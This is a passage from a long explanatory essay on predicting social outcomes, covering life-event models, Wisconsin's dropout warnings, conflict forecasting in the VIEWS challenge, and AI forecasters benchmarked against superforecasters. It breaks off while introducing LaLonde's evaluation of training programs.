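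In the 2024 PreFer contest, a model much like life2vec had an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.59 for the winning model, which combined many decision trees and used about 100 hand-picked variables. Another team also scored 0.57 with the method of *The Book of Life approach* (2025), which turns each person's records into a written biography for a language model to read. The team attributed most of that score to a decision-tree model's prediction included in each biography. But this was weak evidence against language models even then, because the model was small and limits on computing power kept each biography to about three pages. Today's models are much stronger and can read far longer texts.

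A more recent result is more encouraging. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted a larger language model to the histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. Given a person's history up to some point, the model predicted the next recorded event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis. It predicted the kind of event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional model. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%.

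The gain was therefore mostly in timing, which could matter a great deal to an agency deciding when to offer help. But some next events are easy to guess. The end of military service, for example, nearly always follows its start. The test was also about which event came next, whereas a county needs to know whether a particular event will happen by a particular date. LifeSentence shows that language models can learn more from a modest survey than older methods can, but not that they can predict evictions or layoffs well.

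### Why a low R² can still be useful

A list ten times better than chance, like Allegheny County's, can come from a model with a low R². Even the best possible model can have one. Suppose that half of a city's families face a 2% risk of eviction and the other half an 18% risk, and that a model knows every family's risk exactly. The average risk is 10%, so the total variance of the outcome is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Each family's risk differs from the average by 0.08, so the model accounts for a variance of 0.08² = 0.0064. Its R² is

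0.0064 / 0.09 = 0.07

This model has no learning error, and it divides families into two halves, one with nine times the eviction risk of the other. Among 1,000 families, 100 will be evicted, 90 of them from the higher-risk half. A city that could help 500 families would reach 90 of those 100 by using the model, but only about 50 by choosing at random.

R² can approach 1 for a yes-or-no outcome only if nearly every case has a risk close to zero or 100%. The winning model's R² of 0.05 for eviction in the Challenge therefore does not show that the model was useless for targeting, or that it missed most of what anyone could have known.

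But 82% of the families in the higher-risk half will not be evicted. That matters little if the city offers them advice or a small grant, because helping someone who would have managed anyway costs little, but it matters far more if a landlord uses the same model to turn them away. The same R² can be good enough for one decision and much too low for another, so to decide whether a model is accurate enough, an agency has to compare the harm from flagging people wrongly with the harm from missing people who are at risk.

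### Wisconsin's early warnings

Wisconsin's experience shows that even an accurate prediction may change little. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System gave every middle school student a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating from high school on time. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, a score of 60 meant that 60% of very similar students in earlier years had graduated on time. The system used more than 40 facts about each student and their school, including test scores, absences, discipline, family income and race, and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk.

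Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined nearly a decade of its predictions for more than 200,000 students. About 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk students. High-risk students were therefore ten times as likely not to graduate on time, a gap much like the one between the two halves of the invented city, but most of them still did.

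To test whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores were just above or below a cutoff between risk groups. These students were nearly alike, but their schools saw different labels for them. A higher-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be zero. The comparison would also miss any benefit to students on both sides of the cutoff, such as a counselor paying more attention to everyone. Randomized trials of similar systems elsewhere are not much more encouraging. In one trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, the warnings slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

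A warning can help a student only if somebody acts on it. About two-thirds of Wisconsin's school districts used the system regularly. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state did not prescribe what schools should do about a high-risk score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Even a long record of scores and graduations therefore can't show which kinds of help worked.

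The individual scores may not have been necessary either. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about a student's school and district, such as size, budget and average income, predicted dropout nearly as well as the full model. Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by race and income, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Among students in the same kind of school, test scores, race and gender did little to predict who would graduate.

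"Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools" concludes that the state could have directed help to the schools and districts with the lowest predicted graduation rates and raised graduation by at least as much as by targeting individual students. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes." A school can hire more teachers or counselors without explaining to a 12-year-old why a model predicts she will fail, and the state would not need a file on each child to decide where to send the money.

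The conclusion depends on the assumption that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. That could be wrong, since students with a middling chance of filing gained most in the New York experiment with financial aid reminders. If tutoring mainly helps students who are just short of graduating, the state would need to know who they are, though a dropout score alone might not identify them. Targeting by school also misses struggling students in successful schools. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying their result to places with a very different social makeup, such as New York City. Individual scores should be more useful where rich and poor children attend the same schools, because the school would then reveal less about each child.

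## Armed conflict: how far models improve on recent history

Models trained on detailed family records could barely predict which parents would lose a job. National totals might be easier to predict, because chance events in millions of lives often cancel out. That is less true of war deaths than of deaths in car crashes, because one attack provokes another and a single chance event can lead to many more deaths. Models also have fewer than 200 countries to learn from, and most are at peace in any given month.

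### Counting deaths by month and place

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, at Uppsala University in Sweden, records deadly clashes around the world, with a date, a location and a best estimate of the number killed. Forecasters add up the deaths each month, either by country (each total is a "country-month") or, for finer forecasts, by cells on a map grid. The cells are about 55 kilometers across near the equator.

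Nearly all of these counts are zero, so a forecaster who always predicts no deaths will usually be right. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that the count is zero in 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months.

The counts come mostly from news reports, and reporters cannot reach every battlefield. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) point out that some of what looks like chance in conflict may come from missing data, for example on what the leaders of armed groups want.

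### Wars continue, and so does peace

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, explain why last month's violence is such a good guide to this month's. Attacks provoke retaliation, armed groups need time to regroup and resupply, and war weakens the institutions that might end it. They write the simplest version as

y(t) = ρ · y(t − 1) + ε

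where y(t) is the level of violence in month t, ρ is the share that carries over from the month before, and ε is chance.

A test of this idea covered about 50 countries from 2018 to 2024. One model used only a country's recent deaths, monthly for the last six months and in total for the last year. A second also used the country's income, population, type of government and ethnic diversity. In nearly all cases, the model that used only recent deaths forecast the next month at least as well as the second. Results were similar for forecasts three and six months ahead.

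However, Chadefaux and Schincariol included only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths, where history should help most. Countries that have long been at peace all have the same recent record of no deaths, so that record can't show which of them is more likely to see an outbreak. Chadefaux and Schincariol acknowledge this and suggest that forecasting outbreaks may also require information about background causes.

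An agency that wants to send food to people in an existing war mainly needs to know whether the war will continue, but a government that hopes to prevent a war needs to know where violence will break out. A model can score very well overall without helping to predict where that will happen.

### Causes that explain war but barely predict it

The best-known attempt to forecast outbreaks of conflict came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the US government. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published its model, which covered civil wars and collapses of democracy between 1955 and 2003. The model used only a few facts about each country, such as its type of regime, infant mortality and whether its neighbors were at war. It was over 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable.

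As with life2vec's predictions of death, such accuracy is less useful than it sounds because the outcome is rare. If 3 of 160 countries become unstable in a year, a model that correctly classifies 80% of the countries that become unstable and 80% of those that don't will flag about 34 countries. Each flagged country has roughly a 7% chance of becoming unstable, compared with 2% for countries in general.

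Also in 2010, Michael Ward and two colleagues reexamined leading statistical explanations of civil war and found that causes with statistically significant effects added little predictive power. This can happen because significance depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the effect. If civil war broke out in 2.5% of 3,000 country-years (one country in one year) with some risk factor and in 1.5% of 3,000 without it, the difference would be statistically significant. Yet a model using the exact rates would have an R² of only about 0.001, because war is very unlikely either way.

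In 2017 Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann argued in the journal *Science* for lower expectations of conflict forecasting, because much of the data was poor and shifts in world politics could make past wars a bad guide to future ones.

More recent work gives little reason to expect the usual background facts to improve predictions much. Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, grouped African conflicts into three types using 22 datasets on subjects such as climate, roads, income and population. Knowing a conflict's type did not help predict how long it would last or how many people would die, and sometimes made the predictions worse. But they studied conflicts that had already begun, so these facts may still help predict where one will start. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), a neural network that used only the pattern of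 past violence in time and space outperformed a 2020 model that also used political and geographic data.

### The VIEWS challenge

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Oslo and Uppsala, publishes monthly conflict forecasts that governments and aid agencies use. Its team has organized two forecasting contests. In the first, entrants predicted changes in the number of deaths, and most of their models did worse than a forecast of no change.

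For the second, 13 teams submitted 23 models, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Using data up to April 2024, they forecast every month from July 2024 to June 2025, either for all countries or for map cells in Africa and the Middle East. They submitted their forecasts before the period began, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcome.

The organizers wanted a probability for each possible death toll rather than a single number, because very different risks can have the same average. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but an aid agency would prepare for them differently.

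The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes. For each possible toll x, the error is the difference between the forecast probability that the toll will be x or lower and what happened (1 if the toll was x or lower, 0 if not). The CRPS is the sum of the squared errors, and lower is better. If a forecast names a single number, its CRPS is the number of deaths it was off by.

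Suppose one forecast for a month gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, and a second gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. Lower scores are better. If nobody dies, the first forecast scores 1 and the second scores 30. If 101 people die, the first scores 82 and the second still scores 30. The first forecast therefore does far better in a quiet month but far worse in a violent one.

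The organizers also used a log score and an interval score. The log score is based on the probability a forecast gave to the range of tolls that contained the true toll. The interval score favors narrow ranges, as long as they usually contain the true toll.

### A benchmark that replays the last year

The organizers later added a benchmark called Conflictology on the advice of the contest's scoring committee. It treats a country's last 12 monthly death tolls as equally likely outcomes for each month of the coming year. Weather forecasters have long used past records in the same way. If a country had nine months without deaths and three with 10, 20 and 60, Conflictology gives a 75% chance of no deaths and about an 8% chance of each of the other tolls. If all 12 months had no deaths, it gives a 100% chance of no deaths.

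Entrants also made practice forecasts for 2018 to 2023, using only data from before each forecast year. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) lists the results for countries. On the main score, 6 of 16 models beat Conflictology. The table shows the best three and some of the benchmarks.

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score |
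|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder: finds past sequences of deaths that resemble the latest one | 44.9 | 0.68 |
| Observed Markov model: estimates the chance of moving between peace and war | 45.9 | 0.58 |
| ConflictForecast: uses past deaths and topics in the news | 47.5 | 0.62 |
| Conflictology | 49.4 | 0.65 |
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 1.59 |
| Roughly the same deaths as in the last known month | 158.2 | 1.14 |

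ShapeFinder's score was 9% better than Conflictology's and 21% better than forecasting no deaths anywhere. Only the Markov model and ConflictForecast beat every benchmark on all three scores. Choosing the best number of past months to replay for each country didn't help, and the entry that did this scored 54.5.

The last row shows how large the error can be when a forecast assumes that a war will continue. Most of the error comes from 2023, when this forecast scored 679, compared with 54 for forecasting no deaths. The likely explanation is Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray was extremely deadly in autumn 2022. The data for the 2023 forecasts ended that October, and the two sides signed a ceasefire in early November.

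These practice results probably overstate the entrants' skill, because the entrants already knew what had happened in those years when they designed their models. The results were also a poor guide to the real contest. In February 2025, with part of the period scored, PRIO reported that Conflictology was ahead of every entry, both for countries and for map cells. The Markov model was close behind it for countries, as was a model by Patrick Brandt that had scored 132 in the practice years, more than twice as bad as forecasting no deaths.

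In the organizers' evaluation, Mittermaier and colleagues' models came first over the full year among the entries for map cells. Their margin over Conflictology was not reported, nor was whether any entry overtook Conflictology for countries. The only known margin is from the practice years, when their main model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.45 both for forecasting no deaths and for a version of Conflictology that also used neighboring cells.

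Mittermaier and colleagues argue that such a small gap is meaningful when nearly every count is zero. They simulated forecasts that wrongly predicted no deaths in some of the violent cell-months. Each additional 10% of violent cell-months missed worsened the score by about 0.02. Their model's average lead over the best benchmark was 0.007, about equivalent to correctly forecasting three or four more of every hundred violent cell-months. This improvement is real but small for a model with so much more information than a replay.

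### Sudden escalations

The models beat the benchmarks by the smallest margins in the years when the largest wars escalated. In 2021 and 2022, when the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine produced most of the largest errors, Mittermaier and colleagues' main model beat the best benchmark by less than half a percent. In the other four practice years, its margin was 4% to 10%. A few enormous death tolls dominate the scores for 2021 and 2022, which makes any percentage improvement smaller, but the margin was also smaller in absolute terms.

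Their model was better at predicting where people would die than when. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it put the chance of violence below 1%, but many people died. It also raised false alarms in quiet cells close to active fighting. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes a similar problem on the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, where VIEWS's own forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's map. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells. ShapeFinder predicted this for eight cells, and it happened in seven.

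Some entries could not have predicted an outbreak of conflict. In the preprint that announced the contest, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation in a model that estimated each country's future deaths entirely from its past deaths. Such a model can still do well, because most deaths occur in wars that are already under way. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports deaths in 77 countries between August 2024 and July 2025, almost the same period as the contest. The highest tolls were in Ukraine, in Israel and Palestine, and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which were all already at war when the teams made their forecasts.

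Forecasts that rely on recent deaths also lag behind events. When PRIO published VIEWS's forecasts for 2026, the predicted death toll for Sudan had more than doubled within a month as the war there worsened, but it was still below the roughly 7,200 deaths already recorded for 2025.

News reports might give earlier warning, since tensions can appear in the press before anyone is killed. ConflictForecast combined past deaths with 15 topics that a statistical program had found in a large collection of articles. Its results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the news contributed, because the model also used conflict history. The contest is also weak evidence about today's language models, which can read the articles themselves. ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark described by Epoch AI, already tests AI forecasters built on such models with questions generated from a conflict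 database.

### When a weak warning is worth acting on

Defenders of conflict forecasting argue that nobody should expect a yes or no answer about rare events. PRIO gives the example of a policymaker who expects ten deaths next month but would act sooner if they learned there was also a small chance of 1,000.

The contest's main score barely rewards such a warning. Suppose a peaceful country has a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths next month and a 98% chance of none. Forecasting no deaths gives an expected CRPS of 20. Forecasting those exact probabilities gives 19.6, only 2% better. The same warning improves the contest's log score by more than a quarter. A model with a narrow lead on the main score can therefore be much better at identifying countries at risk.

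Whether a warning is worth acting on depends on more than its accuracy. Acting pays if

p × s × L > C

where p is the chance of war, s is the chance that prevention would stop a war that was otherwise coming, L is the cost of the war and C is the cost of prevention. Suppose a war would cost $50 billion and prevention costs $100 million. If prevention stops one war in ten, it pays whenever the risk is above 2%, so a government should act on the 7% warnings from the earlier list, although more than nine in ten are false alarms. If it stops only one war in a hundred, the risk has to be above 20%, and the list is not good enough.

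Published estimates suggest that preventing armed conflict saves much more money than it costs. In *Pathways for Peace* (2018), the United Nations and the World Bank estimated that expanding prevention would save a net $5 billion to $70 billion a year. In a 2024 International Monetary Fund working paper, Hannes Mueller, Christopher Rauh and colleagues estimated a return of $26 to $75 for every dollar spent on prevention in countries without recent violence.

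A forecast adds to these returns only if it helps governments choose where to act. Conflictology can't do this for countries at peace, because it gives them all the same zero risk. For countries already at war, the forecasts have a more modest use. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, said in PRIO's announcement of the 2026 forecasts that they can help people on the ground direct attention and resources to where need is likely to be greatest.

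The success rate of prevention, s, is the least certain number in the calculation. It is a treatment effect, and conflict records are a poor source for it. The records show where diplomats or peacekeepers went and whether war followed, but governments tend to send them where war already looks likely. If a country then stays at peace, the records cannot show whether the mission prevented a war or the warning was a false alarm.

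## World events: AI forecasters compared with the best human forecasters

A statistical conflict model learns from one kind of record, such as monthly death tolls, and predicts only the outcome its designers chose. An AI forecaster can search news and data for evidence on almost any question about a future event and estimate a probability. Until recently, governments had nothing better than human judgment for most such questions.

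### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters are general language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides their research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in July 2026, in which the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in fees, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. Its explanation for the low figure was that a treatment would have to work against more than 200 viruses, pass clinical trials in time, and appeal to people who rarely bother to prevent a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, though all three forecasts could be wrong.

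The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how a leading system, built by the company Cassi AI, reaches its forecasts:

1. A language model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them.
2. The system retrieves recent material and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
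4. Another model examines their reasoning and settles on a final probability.

Many systems then correct the result for habitual errors. The usual method, Platt scaling, amounts to

new odds = k × (old odds)^b

where the developer chooses k and b to fit the system's past forecasts and their outcomes. If a system has been too timid, b is above 1. With k = 1 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. This last step is a simple rule learned from records, much like Burgess's parole score.

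*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, gathers evidence on which steps matter. The choice of language model matters most, but in a tournament in autumn 2025 the research process around the model improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. In a live test of one system, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), turning off search made its Brier score 3.6 times as bad. That system chooses each new search based on what earlier ones found, which worked better than searching once.

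Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, used to think that language models lacked the judgment to compete with people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now argues that human forecasters often rely on judgment only because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the election board's files.

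### Why the answers must lie in the future

Testing an AI forecaster on past events is easiest, but the results can be misleading because the language model's training data may include the outcomes. Telling the model to ignore what it learned doesn't work well. Search can also reveal the outcome, because a page that appears to date from before the event may contain later additions, or the search engine may have its date wrong.

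*AIA Forecaster* describes a program built to catch these leaks, which found them in 1.65% of search results. On past questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, a lead small enough that a few missed leaks could matter. Another system beat the crowd of Metaculus users on 177 past questions, but did not repeat this on a different set. Historical holdout data work for a model that has seen only a table ending on a known date. A system that has read much of the internet may already have seen the outcomes, so it can be tested safely only on events that have not happened yet.

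### Level with the best people

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only such events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and cover topics such as elections and ceasefires. A program generates the rest from databases of conflicts, prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

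A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equally good, since a small or noisy test might miss a real difference. The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. But only a few months earlier, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds had extended the trend in AI scores and expected parity in May 2027.

Metaculus runs a separate comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. It picks the bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the shared ones. A team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts. The table combines the earlier results with those in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

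| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the true outcome to the Pros' probability for it. If the Pros gave the true outcome 70%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 69.8%. The spring interval is more informative than a p-value because it suggests that any remaining difference was small, with the bots at most about 5% below the Pros and at most about 2% above them.

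The best individual forecasters are still mostly human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. A larger team of bots is not always better. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, probably because the weaker ones pulled the median away from the better forecasts. In spring, Metaculus found that the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though there were too few questions of some types to be confident of this.

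According to de Neufville, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. So these contests don't compare AI with unaided human judgment, and nobody knows how large the gap would be if they did.

A tie between AI and the best human forecasters still matters for governments, for the same reason that a tie between a formula and a clinician did. Superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so agencies consult them only on a few important questions. An agency could ask an AI forecaster hundreds of questions every week.

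### What a score of 69 means

ForecastBench reports its results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. The table shows the scores Harford reported in October 2026 and the corresponding Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
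| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialized AI forecasters | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The superforecasters' score of 68.9 is what someone would get by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happens and a 31.1% chance to everything that doesn't. It is not the percentage of questions they get right. Harford concludes that people and machines are both much closer to guessing than to perfect foresight. They look better on the Brier score, where their error is about three-fifths lower than that of someone who always answers 50%. But always answering 50% is easy to beat, because many of the questions are about unlikely events.

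The superforecasters' score of 69 depends on when it was calculated as well as on their skill. They made all their forecasts in July 2024, yet the same forecasts scored 70.6 in spring 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced a larger fall on market questions, from 80.3 to 75.6, to the index's adjustment for difficulty. The questions that set the scale had become harder. The gap between two forecasters' scores on the same day is therefore more informative than either score alone.

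A score near 69 also does not show how much better anyone could do. Suppose half the events in a contest have a 90% chance of happening and the rest have a 10% chance. A forecaster who knew these chances exactly would have an expected Brier score of 0.09, or an index of 70. Nobody could reliably do better without information that better distinguished the events that would happen from those that would not.

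The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think people are already close to such a limit. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they predict that, because of irreducible error, AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The results so far fit their view, but they would look much the same if AI had just reached the human level and were still improving. If much stronger models still only tie with the Pros in 2028, that would be good evidence of a limit on forecasting with the information now available.

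AI systems have matched the best human forecasters at predicting world events, though the forecasts of both leave a great deal uncertain. For now, an official can get a useful probability that a ceasefire will hold from either a superforecaster or a good AI system, but will often still be surprised by the outcome.

### An old baseline and convenient questions

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has raised the strongest objections to the claim of parity. In July 2026, its *Not So Fast* argued that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although earlier research had found that teams do better. They also answered different questions from today's AI systems, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that the institute admits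 becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, because the Pros make new forecasts on the same questions as the bots. Good Judgment itself cited those contests in July, when the published results still showed the Pros winning easily, but the 2026 results no longer support its case. Still, neither contest has tested AI against a team that argues and revises its views over several months, only against a median of ten separate forecasts.

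Many of the questions also suit AI. Good Judgment pointed out in an earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that half of the overall score comes from the database questions, where plentiful data and clear base rates favor AI. Developers can now study how the benchmark generates these questions, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024. Some market questions also have plentiful data and clear base rates, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

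This objection was stronger in April, when superforecasters still led clearly on market questions. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions too. The bots were also close to the Pros on Metaculus's questions, which its staff write by hand. But an agency that mostly asks about unusual political events should probably expect somewhat worse forecasts than the overall scores suggest. Government agencies also ask many questions that suit machines, such as what next quarter's unemployment rate will be, and for these an answer from a time series is just as useful.

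Finally, most of the questions scored so far have short horizons. Those in Metaculus's spring tournament all had answers within about five months. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but most of those with known answers so far are short-term. A forecast for the next few months can help a government decide where to send aid or how much fuel to store, but it is of little use in judging how a pension reform will look in 2040. A tie between AI and human forecasters over five months is no evidence that they would tie over 15 years, and nobody can test long forecasts quickly, whether they come from people or machines.

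People also still have to decide what to ask. When Good Judgment tried using AI to write forecasting questions, the drafts sometimes assumed data that did not exist or left it unclear what would count as a yes. Even an accurate forecast could mislead an agency if the question was badly chosen.

### The price in the prompt

For market questions, ForecastBench provides forecasters with the market's price for each event, which is roughly the probability that traders give it. A system can therefore score well by copying the price.

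Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with market prices, using ForecastBench's own scoring rule. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without that correction, a few of the 527 would look skilled by luck. The comparison was difficult for the forecasters because the market prices were ten days newer than the ones ForecastBench had supplied, and more accurate. But even against the older prices, about three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying those prices.

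Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each did beat it if tested alone. Dominus considers separate tests fair because others had singled out both before the analysis. That reasoning works for the superforecasters but is weaker for Cassi's system, which had drawn attention for scoring high on many of the same questions.

Seeing the market price helps weaker systems a great deal. ForecastBench's own test models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by copying it exactly. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) likewise found that general language models added almost no information to the price, while superforecasters added much more.

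Leading systems may do more than copy the market price, since copying alone would not have let Cassi's system beat the price that ForecastBench supplied by so much. Superforecasters also use the price, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. A market price pools the judgments of everyone who has bet on the event, so an AI forecaster relies on human judgment to the extent that it uses the price. City officials who want to know how many tenants will lose their homes next year have no such price to use.

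According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on the US central bank's interest rate decisions and found it no better than the market. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters did better than the market in September 2025, when they were certain of a rate cut and market prices implied a probability of a little over 90%. One decision proves very little, but Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on interest rate decisions.

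### The speed of AI progress

The forecasters who do so well elsewhere badly underestimated AI itself. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

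One surprise does not prove a 5% forecast wrong, because one in 20 such events should happen. But the errors mostly ran in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collected many of them:

- In December 2024, the median answer in a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.
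- Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion in July.

Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI researchers did somewhat better, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Faster progress in the models would raise both test scores and revenue, so these errors are better evidence of one large mistake than of many separate ones. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have had little visible effect on total output or employment by now.

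The records contained a warning of the burst of discoveries that people failed to predict, because AI had been improving faster since 2024. Their failure would not have surprised Popper. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster improvement would last, so he often forecast a point midway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also extended some trends on the wrong scale. If a system's score has doubled from 2% to 4%, an equal improvement starting from 10% may take it to 20% rather than 12%. Forecasters had to judge how far back to look and which curve to extend, and most people and machines chose badly.

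Favoring the status quo usually helps forecasters, but it may have made this worse. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots include a reminder that good forecasters give the status quo extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most ceasefires and elections, but it would mislead a forecaster when change is speeding up. Nobody has shown how much of the error it explains.

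Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an exceptionally rapid rise in AI abilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario was still closer than most forecasts. But with so many forecasts, some were bound to come close, and a government could not have known in advance which to trust.

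Even people who predicted AI's abilities well have been worse at predicting its consequences. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that developed into agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Technical forecasters could extend past trends in test scores or computing power, but a government has no similar trend for predicting how voters will respond to AI.

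## Past policies: how well their results carry over to new places and new rules

An AI forecaster can estimate how many evictions a city should expect next year, but the city also needs to know how many fewer there would be if it offered rent grants. It can look at the records of similar programs, but the people in those programs might have done well anyway, and the programs might not work as well in a new place. A benefit that helps a few hundred people might also work differently once everyone is legally entitled to it.

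### What the trainees would have earned anyway

Suppose that motivated workers earn $30,000 a year and other workers earn $20,000, whether or not they take a training course. Motivated workers make up 80% of those who take the course and 30% of those who don't. Trainees then earn $28,000 on average and everyone else earns $23,000, so the course seems to raise earnings by $5,000 although it has no effect. Motivation is a confounder, a factor that influences both who takes part in a program and how they do afterwards. An analyst who knew how motivated each person was could compare trainees with equally motivated people who didn't take the course and would find no difference, but few records include motivation.

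A randomized trial removes confounding, because chance decides who takes part. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) used such a trial to test how well analysts could estimate a program's effect without one. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to Americans with very poor prospects, including former prisoners, and chose them at random from the qualified applicants. In 1978, men in the program earned $886 more on average than men in the control group.

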